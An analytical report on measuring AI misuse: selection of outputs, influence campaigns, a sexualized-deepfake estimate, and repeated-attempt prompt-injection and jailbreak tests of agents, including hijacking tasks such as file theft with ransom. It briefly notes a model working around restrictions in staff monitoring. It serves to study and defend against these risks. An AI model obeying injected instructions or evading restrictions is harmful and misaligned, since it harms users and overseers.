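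The replies' persuasiveness didn't seem to come from false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Selecting for persuasion therefore doesn't necessarily select for false claims, and a filter that removed them might not remove the gain in persuasion.

These effects were measured in paid participants who had agreed to discuss politics. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that it is unclear how many people would sit through such a conversation otherwise. Outside the experiment, selection might matter more if a better opening reply keeps people talking, or less if they leave before the later replies can affect them. The experiment can't show which, because participants had to complete at least two turns to be paid.

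### When selection matters

Selection helps most when ordinary outputs often have faults that the selector can see. This was true of fake photographs in 2024, when a distorted hand could show both the selector and the audience that an image was fake. It was also true of GPT-3's articles, some of which failed to make their intended point. In such cases an ordinary user can gain a lot by choosing from a few attempts, and the average output is a poor guide to what audiences see.

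As models improve, they make fewer of these obvious mistakes, so discarding failures helps less. Selection can also lower the detection rate only so far, because people call some real photographs fake. If they do so 26% of the time and call a new generator's average image fake 30% of the time, selection can lower that rate by only about four points before the fakes look as real as typical photographs. The average-case figure would then be nearly right for selected images too, because ordinary images would be almost as deceptive as the best ones. A small gain from selection therefore doesn't show that a generator is safe.

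By this reasoning, selection should matter less for short voice recordings than for video. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which people could not tell 20-second AI recordings from real voices, and other research in which people spotted fake videos much more often than chance. But both findings predate current generators, and video in particular may have less room for improvement now.

Persuasion has no comparable floor, since an article or a reply can always, in principle, be more convincing. The gain from selection is limited by how much the outputs vary and how well anyone can predict their effects. When a commercial model answers the same instruction repeatedly, the gain seems to be small even with a trained scoring model, and a user choosing by intuition would probably gain less. For those users, the average effect is a good estimate, provided the evaluator measured it with the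 instruction they would use.

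## What is seen of AI misuse in the world

In the experiments above, researchers decided which outputs people saw. Outside a laboratory, that depends on what users publish, what platforms promote and what audiences share. If each of these steps favored convincing content, audiences would mostly see the most convincing outputs. Field evidence only weakly supports the idea that they do. A few posts get most of the attention, but this seems to depend more on who posted them or how entertaining they are than on how convincing they are.

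### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a website run by a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 20, 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites, mostly the hyperpartisan Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the outlet. From then on, they had a language model rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is clear because the wording suddenly became original and one article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

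Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used the site's switch to AI as a natural experiment. They collected nearly everything on the site before the public learned who ran it, and analyzed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The comparison leaves out the two months before the switch, because output had dropped then and including them would have exaggerated the rise. The researchers can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

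The range of topics also seems to have widened. A statistical model described each article as a mix of 28 topics, and the average entropy of the mix, which is higher when an article covers more topics, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures variety only within articles, so a site on which every article covered a different single topic would score zero. Better evidence is that the operators could now take stories from mainstream outlets, because the language model added the slant that they had previously needed hyperpartisan sites to supply. Coverage of crime and guns also rose, even after an adjustment for articles about the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

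To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveyed 880 American adults. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main point. The AI-assisted ones were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. With only ten articles from each period, the survey could have missed a modest difference.

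The researchers drew the articles at random, so this was an average-case evaluation of what the site published. That method suits DC Weekly because the site seems to have published nearly everything it generated. Some articles went online with the model's notes about the requested political slant still in them, so the operators can't have read every article carefully, let alone picked the best of several versions. They did apparently use AI to select source articles, since other leaked notes show a model scoring them by importance.

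The site's biggest success came from a few exceptional stories. It helped spread more than a dozen invented ones, including a claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the U.S. Congress, repeated that claim on social media. Wack and colleagues think the thousands of rewritten articles mainly served to make the site look like a real newspaper. A test of the average article would therefore have missed the operation's most damaging content. However, the operators crafted these stories deliberately rather than picking the best of many model outputs.

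### How far reported campaigns reached

OpenAI publishes reports on influence campaigns whose accounts it has banned. It rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (a campaign confined to one platform) to 6. Campaigns reach category 4 when mainstream media carry their content. The scale measures how far a campaign spread, which may differ from how many people it persuaded.

Two of the highest ratings appeared in October 2026, when OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The operators of the Russian campaign, which OpenAI rated 5, ran a fake research center in Latin America and spread false claims about Ukraine and local politics. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), they spread a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government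 was about to shut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

The Iranian operators, whose campaign OpenAI rated 4, invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that nearly 100 articles appeared under these names in about a dozen outlets, one with nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

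The same people produced the articles and comments with the same tools, so the difference is most likely because the articles reached an outlet's existing audience. OpenAI found more broadly that campaigns that placed stories in established media reached more people than campaigns that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Getting published didn't always require convincing an editor, though. One of the Iranian personas posted in a community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication.

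The Russian campaign's rating is also weak evidence about the quality of AI outputs, because AI-made fakes were a minority of the operators' work. In the episode that drew a response from a member of the European Parliament, the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured a divisive nationalist. The fake recording and similar forgeries are better evidence that AI-assisted content can spread. But a government may deny a dangerous rumor before many people believe it, so a denial shows only that officials took the rumor seriously, not that the public believed it.

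Most reported campaigns reach far fewer people. The table combines the October cases with those from OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) and three of its 2026 reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*.

| Campaign | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese accounts criticizing U.S. technology policy | Little or no reaction to most posts | 1 |
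| Russian videos with an AI newsreader | 87 to 63,300 views per video | 2 |
| Russian promotion of a fake expert institute | Few views for typical posts, 10,000 to 20,000 followers for its Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Russian content farm linked to the Rybar network | 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one prompt | High 3 |
| Iranian fake journalists | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
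| Russian fake research center | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The Rybar case comes close to a controlled test of whether content determines reach. An operator used a single prompt to generate seven short posts, and six different accounts on X each published one. The most-viewed post, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views. The least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. Views differed by a factor of about 2,600 and followers by a factor of about 725, which leaves a factor of about 3.6 for everything else, including the wording, the timing and how active the followers were. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered most. This is only one batch, but an evaluator who used views to measure quality would have ranked these posts almost entirely by who published them.

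Follower counts don't fully explain how many views the newsreader videos got. The operation posted them on one YouTube channel and one TikTok channel with about 1,900 followers each, yet the most-viewed video got over 700 times as many views as the least-viewed. The difference must have come from something about the individual videos or from luck in how the platforms recommended them. Even so, OpenAI found no sign that other people reshared the YouTube videos or that news media cited them.

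### Whether wide reach means convincing content

Unequal reach makes the average post that people see different from the average post that users publish, but only if reach is related to how convincing posts are. The difference between the two averages is exactly

correlation × σ × (standard deviation of views / mean views)

where the correlation is between a post's views and how convincing it is, and σ is the standard deviation of convincingness across posts.

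Suppose 99 posts get 100 views each and one gets 10,000, about half of all views. The standard deviation of views is then about five times the mean. If the correlation between views and convincingness were only 0.1, the average post people see would be half a standard deviation more convincing than the average published post. It would be half a standard deviation less convincing if the correlation were −0.1, and equally convincing if there were no correlation. Very unequal reach therefore amplifies even a weak tendency for convincing, or unconvincing, posts to get more views.

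AI-generated misinformation posts are somewhat more likely to go viral than other misinformation posts. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) counted a misinformation post as viral if its total reposts, likes and replies were in the top 1% for its month and type of media. On average, AI-generated content was 1.56 times as common among viral image posts as among all image posts, and 1.25 times as common for videos. An AI-generated image therefore had roughly a 1.6% chance of going viral, compared with 1% for all image posts.

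*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) analyzed 82,076 posts on X that carried a Community Note, a correction that other users write and rate. Notes on 6,024 of them said the content was AI-generated. These posts were more likely to go viral than other misinformation, even though they came from accounts with fewer followers. Believability doesn't seem to be the reason, since they were less believable than other misinformation. They were also more positive in tone and more often about entertainment. Platforms and audiences were evidently selecting posts for something other than how well they deceived people.

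A language model that knew all the posts were misleading rated their believability. Human coders mostly agreed with its ratings when they compared pairs of posts. The model rated whether a general audience might accept a post as true, so a flawless picture of an absurd event would score low. To use the formula above, an evaluator would need the correlation between how believable AI posts are and how far they spread, which comparing AI posts with other posts doesn't establish.

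People share obviously artificial pictures because they find them funny, want to express a political loyalty or see other people sharing them. The fake photographs of the Pope in a puffer jacket spread despite visible errors. Such sharing can still do harm, for example by humiliating someone, but a test of how many viewers mistake an image for a photograph wouldn't measure that harm.

Scams work differently, because a scammer doesn't need many people to believe a message. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a fake dating service whose operators bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men with expensive tastes. A chatbot and then human workers talked with the men who responded. Men who doubted the advertisement could ignore it, so the later messages went mostly to those who had found the earlier ones believable. An average over everyone who saw the advertisement would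 describe these men badly, even if the scammers never chose among outputs. The scammers' own records suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

Wide reach also doesn't show that a campaign changed anyone's mind. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats it as an open question whether foreign influence campaigns affect public opinion, although AI can increase their quantity and quality.

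### Counting harmful images by random sampling

For some kinds of misuse, the average is the right measure, and an evaluator doesn't need to know which outputs spread. A sexualized image of a real person, for example, can harm that person even if it is crude and hardly anyone sees it, so the total harm depends mainly on how many such images exist.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for Grok, described in the first section, is the clearest example. Users of X could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and the account automatically posted the result publicly. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that the group sampled only these public posts. The posts it sampled from therefore included images that users might have discarded if they had received them privately. Popular images were no more likely to be sampled than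 ignored ones.

The group estimated the number of sexualized images by multiplying their 65% share of a 20,000-image sample by the total number of images. The Decoder reports that the published result was 3,002,712. Sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images, so the last few digits are not meaningful. The estimate for sexualized images of children is much less precise because it is based on only 101 cases.

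The definition of a sexualized image affects these estimates far more than sampling error does. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a separate analysis for *The New York Times*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million images from a nine-day period, or about 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. They ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted images of men and children, and it included people in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear. The 24-point gap between the estimates is about 36 times the margin of sampling error, and a larger sample would not have narrowed it.

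A larger sample doesn't reduce classification error either. Like the judge errors in the repeated-sampling experiments, these errors matter most for the rarest category. The group used AI to help classify the images. If its method wrongly labeled one in 1,000 of the other images as a sexualized image of a child, about 20 of the 101 cases would be wrong unless somebody caught the errors.

The estimate also covers only Grok's public posts on X. Conger and colleagues note that its separate app and website let users generate sexual content in private, which the estimate leaves out. It also doesn't count victims. Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for sexual deepfakes that has since closed, once held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 for each person. If Grok's users also targeted the same people repeatedly, there were far fewer victims than images. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded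 X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group cautioned that it hadn't examined the original photographs or determined whether people had consented.

These limits concern what the group counted, but they don't weaken the case for using an average, because choosing the most realistic image from each batch wouldn't have made the others harmless. A pre-release test with realistic requests could have estimated the rate, but it couldn't have predicted the volume. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Elon Musk shared his own Grok pictures on December 31, and about 14 times as many in the next nine.

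### What investigators and viewers miss

Outside such samples, most knowledge of AI misuse comes from cases that somebody noticed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made sexual images on the forum 4chan, gives three reasons why earlier research overlooked victims who weren't famous: they are scattered, they get little public attention, and images of them don't spread far. A researcher who starts from well-known cases will therefore find mostly celebrity victims.

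Asking people directly avoids some of this bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. That is about 350 people, few of whom are likely to appear in a database of reported incidents. The survey still misses people who don't know that such images of them exist.

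The data from Community Notes have a similar gap. Drolsbach and colleagues identified AI content by what the notes said about it, so a fake entered their AI group only if someone had recognized it as AI-made. If a convincing fake fooled everyone, it got no note. If users knew that the claim was false but not that AI had made the picture, the post counted as ordinary misinformation. Both omissions make AI posts as a group look less believable than they are. The finding that unbelievable AI content spreads widely can still hold despite this gap, but the finding that AI content is less believable than other misinformation is less certain.

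OpenAI's reports cover only operators who used its models and got caught. Some were careless enough to have ChatGPT write their progress reports, which gave investigators much of their evidence. A more careful group that ran an open model on its own computers might never appear. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The posts OpenAI could find had almost no audience. But the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so the surviving posts may understate how many people saw the campaign.

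Other biases make campaigns look more successful than they were. Operators want to impress their superiors, and NPR reports that the Russian group took credit for events it hadn't caused. Successful campaigns also attract fact-checkers and journalists, while a campaign that nobody reads may go unrecorded. The known cases therefore overrepresent successes as well as crude, easily caught failures, and nobody knows the net effect.

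Ordinary viewers face the same problem when they judge their own ability to spot fakes. Suppose someone sees 500 crude fakes and 500 convincing ones over a year, and notices 90% of the crude ones but only 20% of the convincing ones.

| | Crude | Convincing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes the person sees | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Fakes the person notices | 450 | 100 | 550 |

Suppose a person sees 1,000 AI-generated fakes and catches 55% of them. The other 450 look like ordinary photographs, so the person remembers only the fakes they caught. Those are mostly crude, which makes AI images seem easier to spot than they are. Researchers running an experiment can count the misses because they know which images are fake, but in daily life viewers usually learn of a miss only if someone else exposes the fake.

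Better image generators would make this illusion stronger. If all 1,000 fakes were convincing, the same person would notice only 200 and might conclude that there were fewer fakes than before.

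## How developers and governments test at many attempts

Developers and governments can test models for weaknesses before anyone misuses them. Developers publish many of their results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards now include success rates after as many as 200 attempts, but these are for attacks on people who use AI agents. When Anthropic tests how its agents respond to users who ask for harmful help, it reports averages.

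### Attacks on users and misuse by users

An agent is a model that acts on a user's behalf, for example by reading email or running code. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in material the agent will read. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. The user is the victim of this kind of attack. In misuse by the user, the user deliberately asks the agent for something harmful, such as malware. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has separate sections for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get past a model's refusals.

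A user who wants malware has to recognize a working version among the outputs, but an outsider who injects instructions into an agent doesn't have to choose, because the harm happens as soon as the agent obeys. Success at n attempts therefore measures the outsider's chance of causing harm without the correction for selection errors that estimates of user misuse often need.

### The U.S. hijacking exercise

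The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested repeated attacks on an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes five malicious tasks, which ranged in severity from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

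The average success rate over the five tasks was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, 25 attempts would almost certainly have brought the figure to 100%, so the remaining failures must come from attacks that rarely or never work. An attack that fails 25 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 11% (at 95% confidence), so more attempts could raise the figure above 80%.

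CAISI also warns against relying on the average success rate across tasks, because stealing someone's files does far more damage than sending a harmless email. File theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously.

Better attacks raised success more than repetition did. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using some of the agent's ordinary tasks, then tested them on tasks they had held back, which avoided the winner's curse. The success rate was 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. This comparison and the one for repetition used different sets of tasks, so the increases are only roughly comparable.

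### Results at 1 to 100 attempts

The security company Gray Swan runs a prompt injection benchmark that has been used to test several developers' models. The table combines results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.

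| Model | Results from | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 0.5% | – | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | July 2026 | – | – | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | – | – | 20.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
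| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | September 2026 | – | – | 9.2% | – |

Only rows from the same date are comparable. Opus 5 appears twice, and its rate at 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September. Between those dates, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and changed which safeguards ran during the test.

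Even the single-attempt rates don't describe an average attack, because attackers had already done much of the selecting. Gray Swan started from attacks submitted to public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked well across several models. Models targeted in those competitions also tend to do worse, because some of the attacks were tailored to them, so Anthropic now leaves those models out.

For the most resistant models, the results at 15 attempts add little information beyond the average. Fable 5.1 obeyed an attack in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. Multiplying that by 15 gives 1.05%, almost exactly the 1.0% reported for 15 attempts. The bigger uncertainty comes from having only five successes. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate per run could be from about 0.02% to 0.16%.

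The same shortcut fails for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts. If each attempt had the average 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded in 99% of scenarios, but the measured figure was 63%. As in the experiments on harmful requests, some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

### Results at 200 attempts

Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which improves its attacks by learning from earlier ones. In Anthropic's September tests, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. It ran the tests with and without safeguards called probes, which check incoming material for injected instructions. A second version of Shade had trained for longer on more varied attacks.

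| Model | Older attacker: attempts | Older attacker: scenarios | Newer attacker: attempts | Newer attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, no probes | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5, no probes | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, with probes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

(The Opus 5 rows are for the model with its reasoning stage switched on.)

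Opus 5 with probes resisted more than 99% of the older attacker's attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in more than a quarter of the scenarios. Against the newer attacker, probes cut the share of successful attempts by a factor of five, but every scenario still had at least one success. The probes help against an attacker who gets one or two tries, but in these scenarios they give almost no protection against one who gets 200.

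The newer attacker also reversed the two models' safety ranking. A developer who tested only with the older attacker would have rated Opus 5 as the safer model, however many attempts the test included.

In these coding tests, filters for cybersecurity content sent most of the requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. All of the newer attacker's successes came from requests that Opus 4.8 answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the redirected requests, because the filters didn't choose them at random. But users use the whole system, so the combined success rate for both models is the relevant one for estimating harm.

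Some of the other tests are too small to rank models. In one set of 14 scenarios, the agent operated a computer through its screen. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario (0.07% of attempts, 14% of scenarios). Five attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario (0.18% of attempts, 7% of scenarios). Fable 5.1 looks safer by attempt rate and Opus 5 by the share of scenarios, and Anthropic attributes the difference in attempt rates to noise.

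Earlier in the year, the results for this kind of agent were much worse. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded. The 78.6% and 57.1% figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so they probably also come from 14 scenarios. If so, the margin of error on 78.6% runs from about 49% to 95%.

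### Tests of misuse by users

Anthropic has the data to calculate a ten-attempt result for one of its misuse tests. It gave Claude Code, its programming agent, 61 malicious requests and ran each one ten times, without the extra safeguards that may protect the released product. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time, so about 59 of the 610 runs were not refusals.

Those 59 runs could have come from as few as six requests or as many as 59. A user who tried a random request ten times would therefore have had between a 10% and a 97% chance of getting at least one answer that wasn't a refusal. Anthropic could replace this range with a single number, without any new runs, by counting the requests that the model failed to refuse at least once. That count might also change the comparison with Opus 5, which refused less often (83.6%) but could have failed to refuse as few as ten requests.

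A non-refusal isn't necessarily useful malware, so someone would still have to check the answers.

Anthropic reports only a refusal rate for each model on a test of 112 malicious tasks on a computer. Mythos 5.1's rate of 85.71% equals 96 refusals in 112, which is consistent with a single run of each task. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5, that model refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared, although it resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5. A low rate of successful attacks on users is therefore no evidence that a model resists misuse by users.

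Anthropic treats influence campaigns differently. It removed most of the safety training from a copy of Mythos 5.1 and had it run simulated social media campaigns in two scenarios, eight times each at every difficulty level. It reports the median score at the hardest level, which was 29.5 out of 32 for a campaign to suppress votes and 28.5 for one to inflame social divisions. The median describes what a typical operator would get. If many operators ran campaigns and only the best mattered, the highest of the eight scores would be more informative. For Mythos 5.1, that score could be at most 3.5 points above the median. For Claude Sonnet 5, whose median in the voting scenario was 18.5, it could be up to 13.5 points above.

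### What official and company rules ask for

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most explicit that tests should match what real misusers can do. Developers who sign it commit to match the elicitation capabilities of the misusers relevant to each serious risk, meaning their ability to get a model to show what it can do, for example with better prompts, tools or more computing time. The code sets no number of attempts. But if a likely misuser could make 1,000 attempts at a request, testing each request once would be hard to reconcile with that commitment unless the developer also forecast the effect of the other 999 attempts.

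In the United States, CAISI recommends testing with repeated attempts where attackers can retry easily. It doesn't say how many attempts are enough, and it chose 25 for a demonstration.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework places a model in the higher of two tiers for harmful manipulation if it can run deceptive influence operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships with its targets and change their beliefs over the long term. Anthropic's summary of this definition gives no success rate. A model that managed such an operation once in eight tries could arguably meet it, even though its median score would suggest that it couldn't. Anthropic classified Mythos 5.1 as inconclusive because the targets in its test were simulated people, not because of the missing success rate.

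Anthropic gives margins of error for some results, such as 90% ± 5% for appropriate responses in longer conversations about elections. In its tables of agent tests, it highlights the best and second-best scores but warns that the ranking does not account for the margin of error.

### The case for small tests

Running an agent costs much more than sampling a short answer. Repeating the 61 malicious coding requests 10,000 times each would take 610,000 agent runs, and people would have to read at least some of the results. Outside evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, delivered preliminary findings on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access on October 26, 2026.

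In that short test, an early version with its external biological filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, and versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A few samples per request are enough to reveal a failure that happens most of the time.

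Small tests also make it easier to compare models, as long as everyone uses the same number of attempts and the same attacks, which is hard to arrange across companies. Anthropic notes that other developers' models were tested on the Gray Swan benchmark through those developers' public services, which may have had extra safeguards. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 broke down prompt injection results by type of agent, while other developers' cards did not.

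The best argument for small tests is that real attackers may not get many attempts. Anthropic points out that they usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Account bans can limit misuse by users in the same way. Suppose each attempt at a harmful request has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure carries a 5% chance of a ban. The chance of succeeding before a ban is then

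0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05)

or about 2%. An account would last for about 20 attempts on average. Without bans, a user who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of success. For one user with one account, a test with 20 attempts would be about right.

But if 100 people each try until they succeed or lose their accounts, they make up to about 2,000 attempts in total, and the chance that at least one person succeeds is 86%. Bans protect even less against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the developer and can send the same email to thousands of people.

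The single-attempt average is the right figure for that kind of mass attack. If an email succeeded against 0.07% of agents, sending it to 100,000 inboxes would hijack about 70 agents. But 0.07% is an average over many attacks, and a real attacker would send the one that works best.

### From 100 attempts to a million users

A success rate at 100 attempts is much more informative than a single-attempt rate, but it still leaves a wide range of possibilities for a million attempts. For Opus 4.5, the share of attacks that had not yet succeeded fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100. If that share kept falling by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in attempts, the success rate would reach about 96% after a million. The three published figures are also consistent with the remaining 37% never succeeding, in which case the rate would stay at 63%.

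Forecasting from even fewer attempts would have overestimated the success rate here. A Beta distribution that matches Opus 4.5's results at 1 and 10 attempts predicts about 85% success at 100, 22 percentage points more than Gray Swan measured. The fit is sensitive to small errors in the two figures, but rounding can't explain a gap this large. This is another reason to publish the number of successes for each scenario instead of a few points on the curve, so that readers can fit the distribution properly.

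A million users also differ from one user who makes a million attempts, because they ask for different things and some invent new methods and share them. Shade's results suggest that this variety matters more than repetition. The newer attacker succeeded on 91% of single attempts against Opus 5 without probes, while the older one succeeded in only 27 of 40 scenarios even with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic could not have learned how well the newer attacker would do by making more attempts with the older one.

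Developers have responded by building stronger attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated common robustness tests, so the tests no longer separate good models from better ones. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. This approach is limited as a measure of risk. Shade trained on the same 40 Gray Swan scenarios that Anthropic used to score it, so its success rates are useful as a stress test but probably overstate what an attacker would achieve against an unfamiliar system.

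Some failures are too rare for any practical test. Anthropic acknowledges that no feasible number of investigations in its audits for misaligned behavior could characterize the rarest behaviors well. It found some of these behaviors by monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, where the model worked around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. Monitoring can cover far more outputs than a test and records what people really ask for, but it finds a harmful output only after the model has produced it.

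## From per-sample rates to a population-level estimate

To estimate the harm from misuse before release, an evaluator has to combine the model's per-sample rate with assumptions about people: how many will misuse the model, how many outputs each will generate, how well they will choose among them, how many viewers they will reach and how much harm each viewing will do. How to combine these numbers depends on which total the evaluator wants.

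### Three totals

Let A be the number of actors, n the number of outputs each one makes, and p an actor's per-sample rate, which can differ between actors because some write better queries. The expected number of harmful outputs is

A × n × (average p)

This is the only one of the three totals that an average-case rate gives directly, and even here the average can mislead if the busiest actors are also the most skilled. Suppose 1% of 10,000 actors make 1,000 attempts each with a 10% success rate, and the rest make ten attempts each with a 0.1% rate. Multiplying the number of actors by the average number of attempts and the average rate gives about 400 harmful outputs, but the true figure is about 10,100, almost all of it from the 100 busiest actors. An evaluator can avoid this error by averaging n × p over actors instead of averaging n and p separately.

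The expected number of actors who get at least one harmful output is

A × (1 − average of (1 − p)ⁿ)

Putting the average p into this formula makes the result too high, as it does for queries that differ in risk. For a catastrophe that needs only one success, the relevant risk is the chance that at least one actor succeeds. If actors succeed or fail independently, that chance is 1 minus the product of their chances of failing. Jones and colleagues use the same calculation for the aggregate risk they forecast across queries.

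For harm that works through an audience, suppose each actor publishes one output. The expected harm is then

A × v × e × h

where v is the average number of viewings per post, e is the share of viewings in which the viewer is fooled, and h is the harm done each time. If reach has nothing to do with how convincing a post is, e is simply the average over posts.

### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, ten thousand actors use the same image tool, and each makes 20 fake photographs and posts one. The images' quality scores, z, follow a standard normal distribution. An image with score z fools a share Φ(−0.84 + 0.5z) of viewers, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. An image of average quality (z = 0) therefore fools 20% of viewers, and one with z = 2 fools 56%.

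| Images | Share of viewers fooled |
|---|---|
| Average output | 23% |
| Each actor's pick, if the actor's judgment correlates 0.5 with true quality | 37% |
| Each actor's best image | 54% |
| Top 1% of those best images | at least 79% |

An evaluator who tested random outputs would report 23%. That is less than half of what viewers would experience if every actor chose perfectly, and about three-fifths of what they would experience if actors chose with a correlation of 0.5.

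Now suppose the evaluator calls an image harmful if it fools at least half of its viewers. That requires a score of at least 1.68, which 4.6% of outputs reach, so about 9,300 of the 200,000 images are harmful. About 6,100 actors have at least one harmful image, but with a correlation of 0.5, only about 2,000 of them pick one to post.

If each post gets 100 views, there are a million views in total. Viewers are fooled in about 370,000 of them with the realistic selector, compared with 230,000 if actors posted at random. If a platform gave half of all views to the most convincing 1% of posts, the share of views in which someone is fooled would rise from 37% to about 58%. That is close to a worst case, since the field evidence gives little reason to think that platforms promote posts for being convincing.

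The estimate so far assumes that all actors are equally skilled. If half of the variance in quality came from differences between actors, the tool would still produce about 9,300 harmful images, but only about 3,200 actors would have at least one, instead of 6,100. An actor's best image would fool 43% of viewers on average, instead of 54%, because retrying can't make up for a lack of skill.

### Which inputs matter most

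The table varies one input at a time from a baseline of 20 outputs per actor and a selector correlation of 0.5, which gives 37%. The spread is the number that multiplies z. When it changes, the average output still fools 23% of viewers.

| Input | Range | Share of viewers fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per actor | 2 to 200 | 26% to 44% |
| Selector's correlation with true quality | 0.1 to 1 | 25% to 54% |
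| Spread in quality | 0.25 to 1 | 30% to 46% |
| Share fooled by the average output | 11% to 45% | 21% to 62% |

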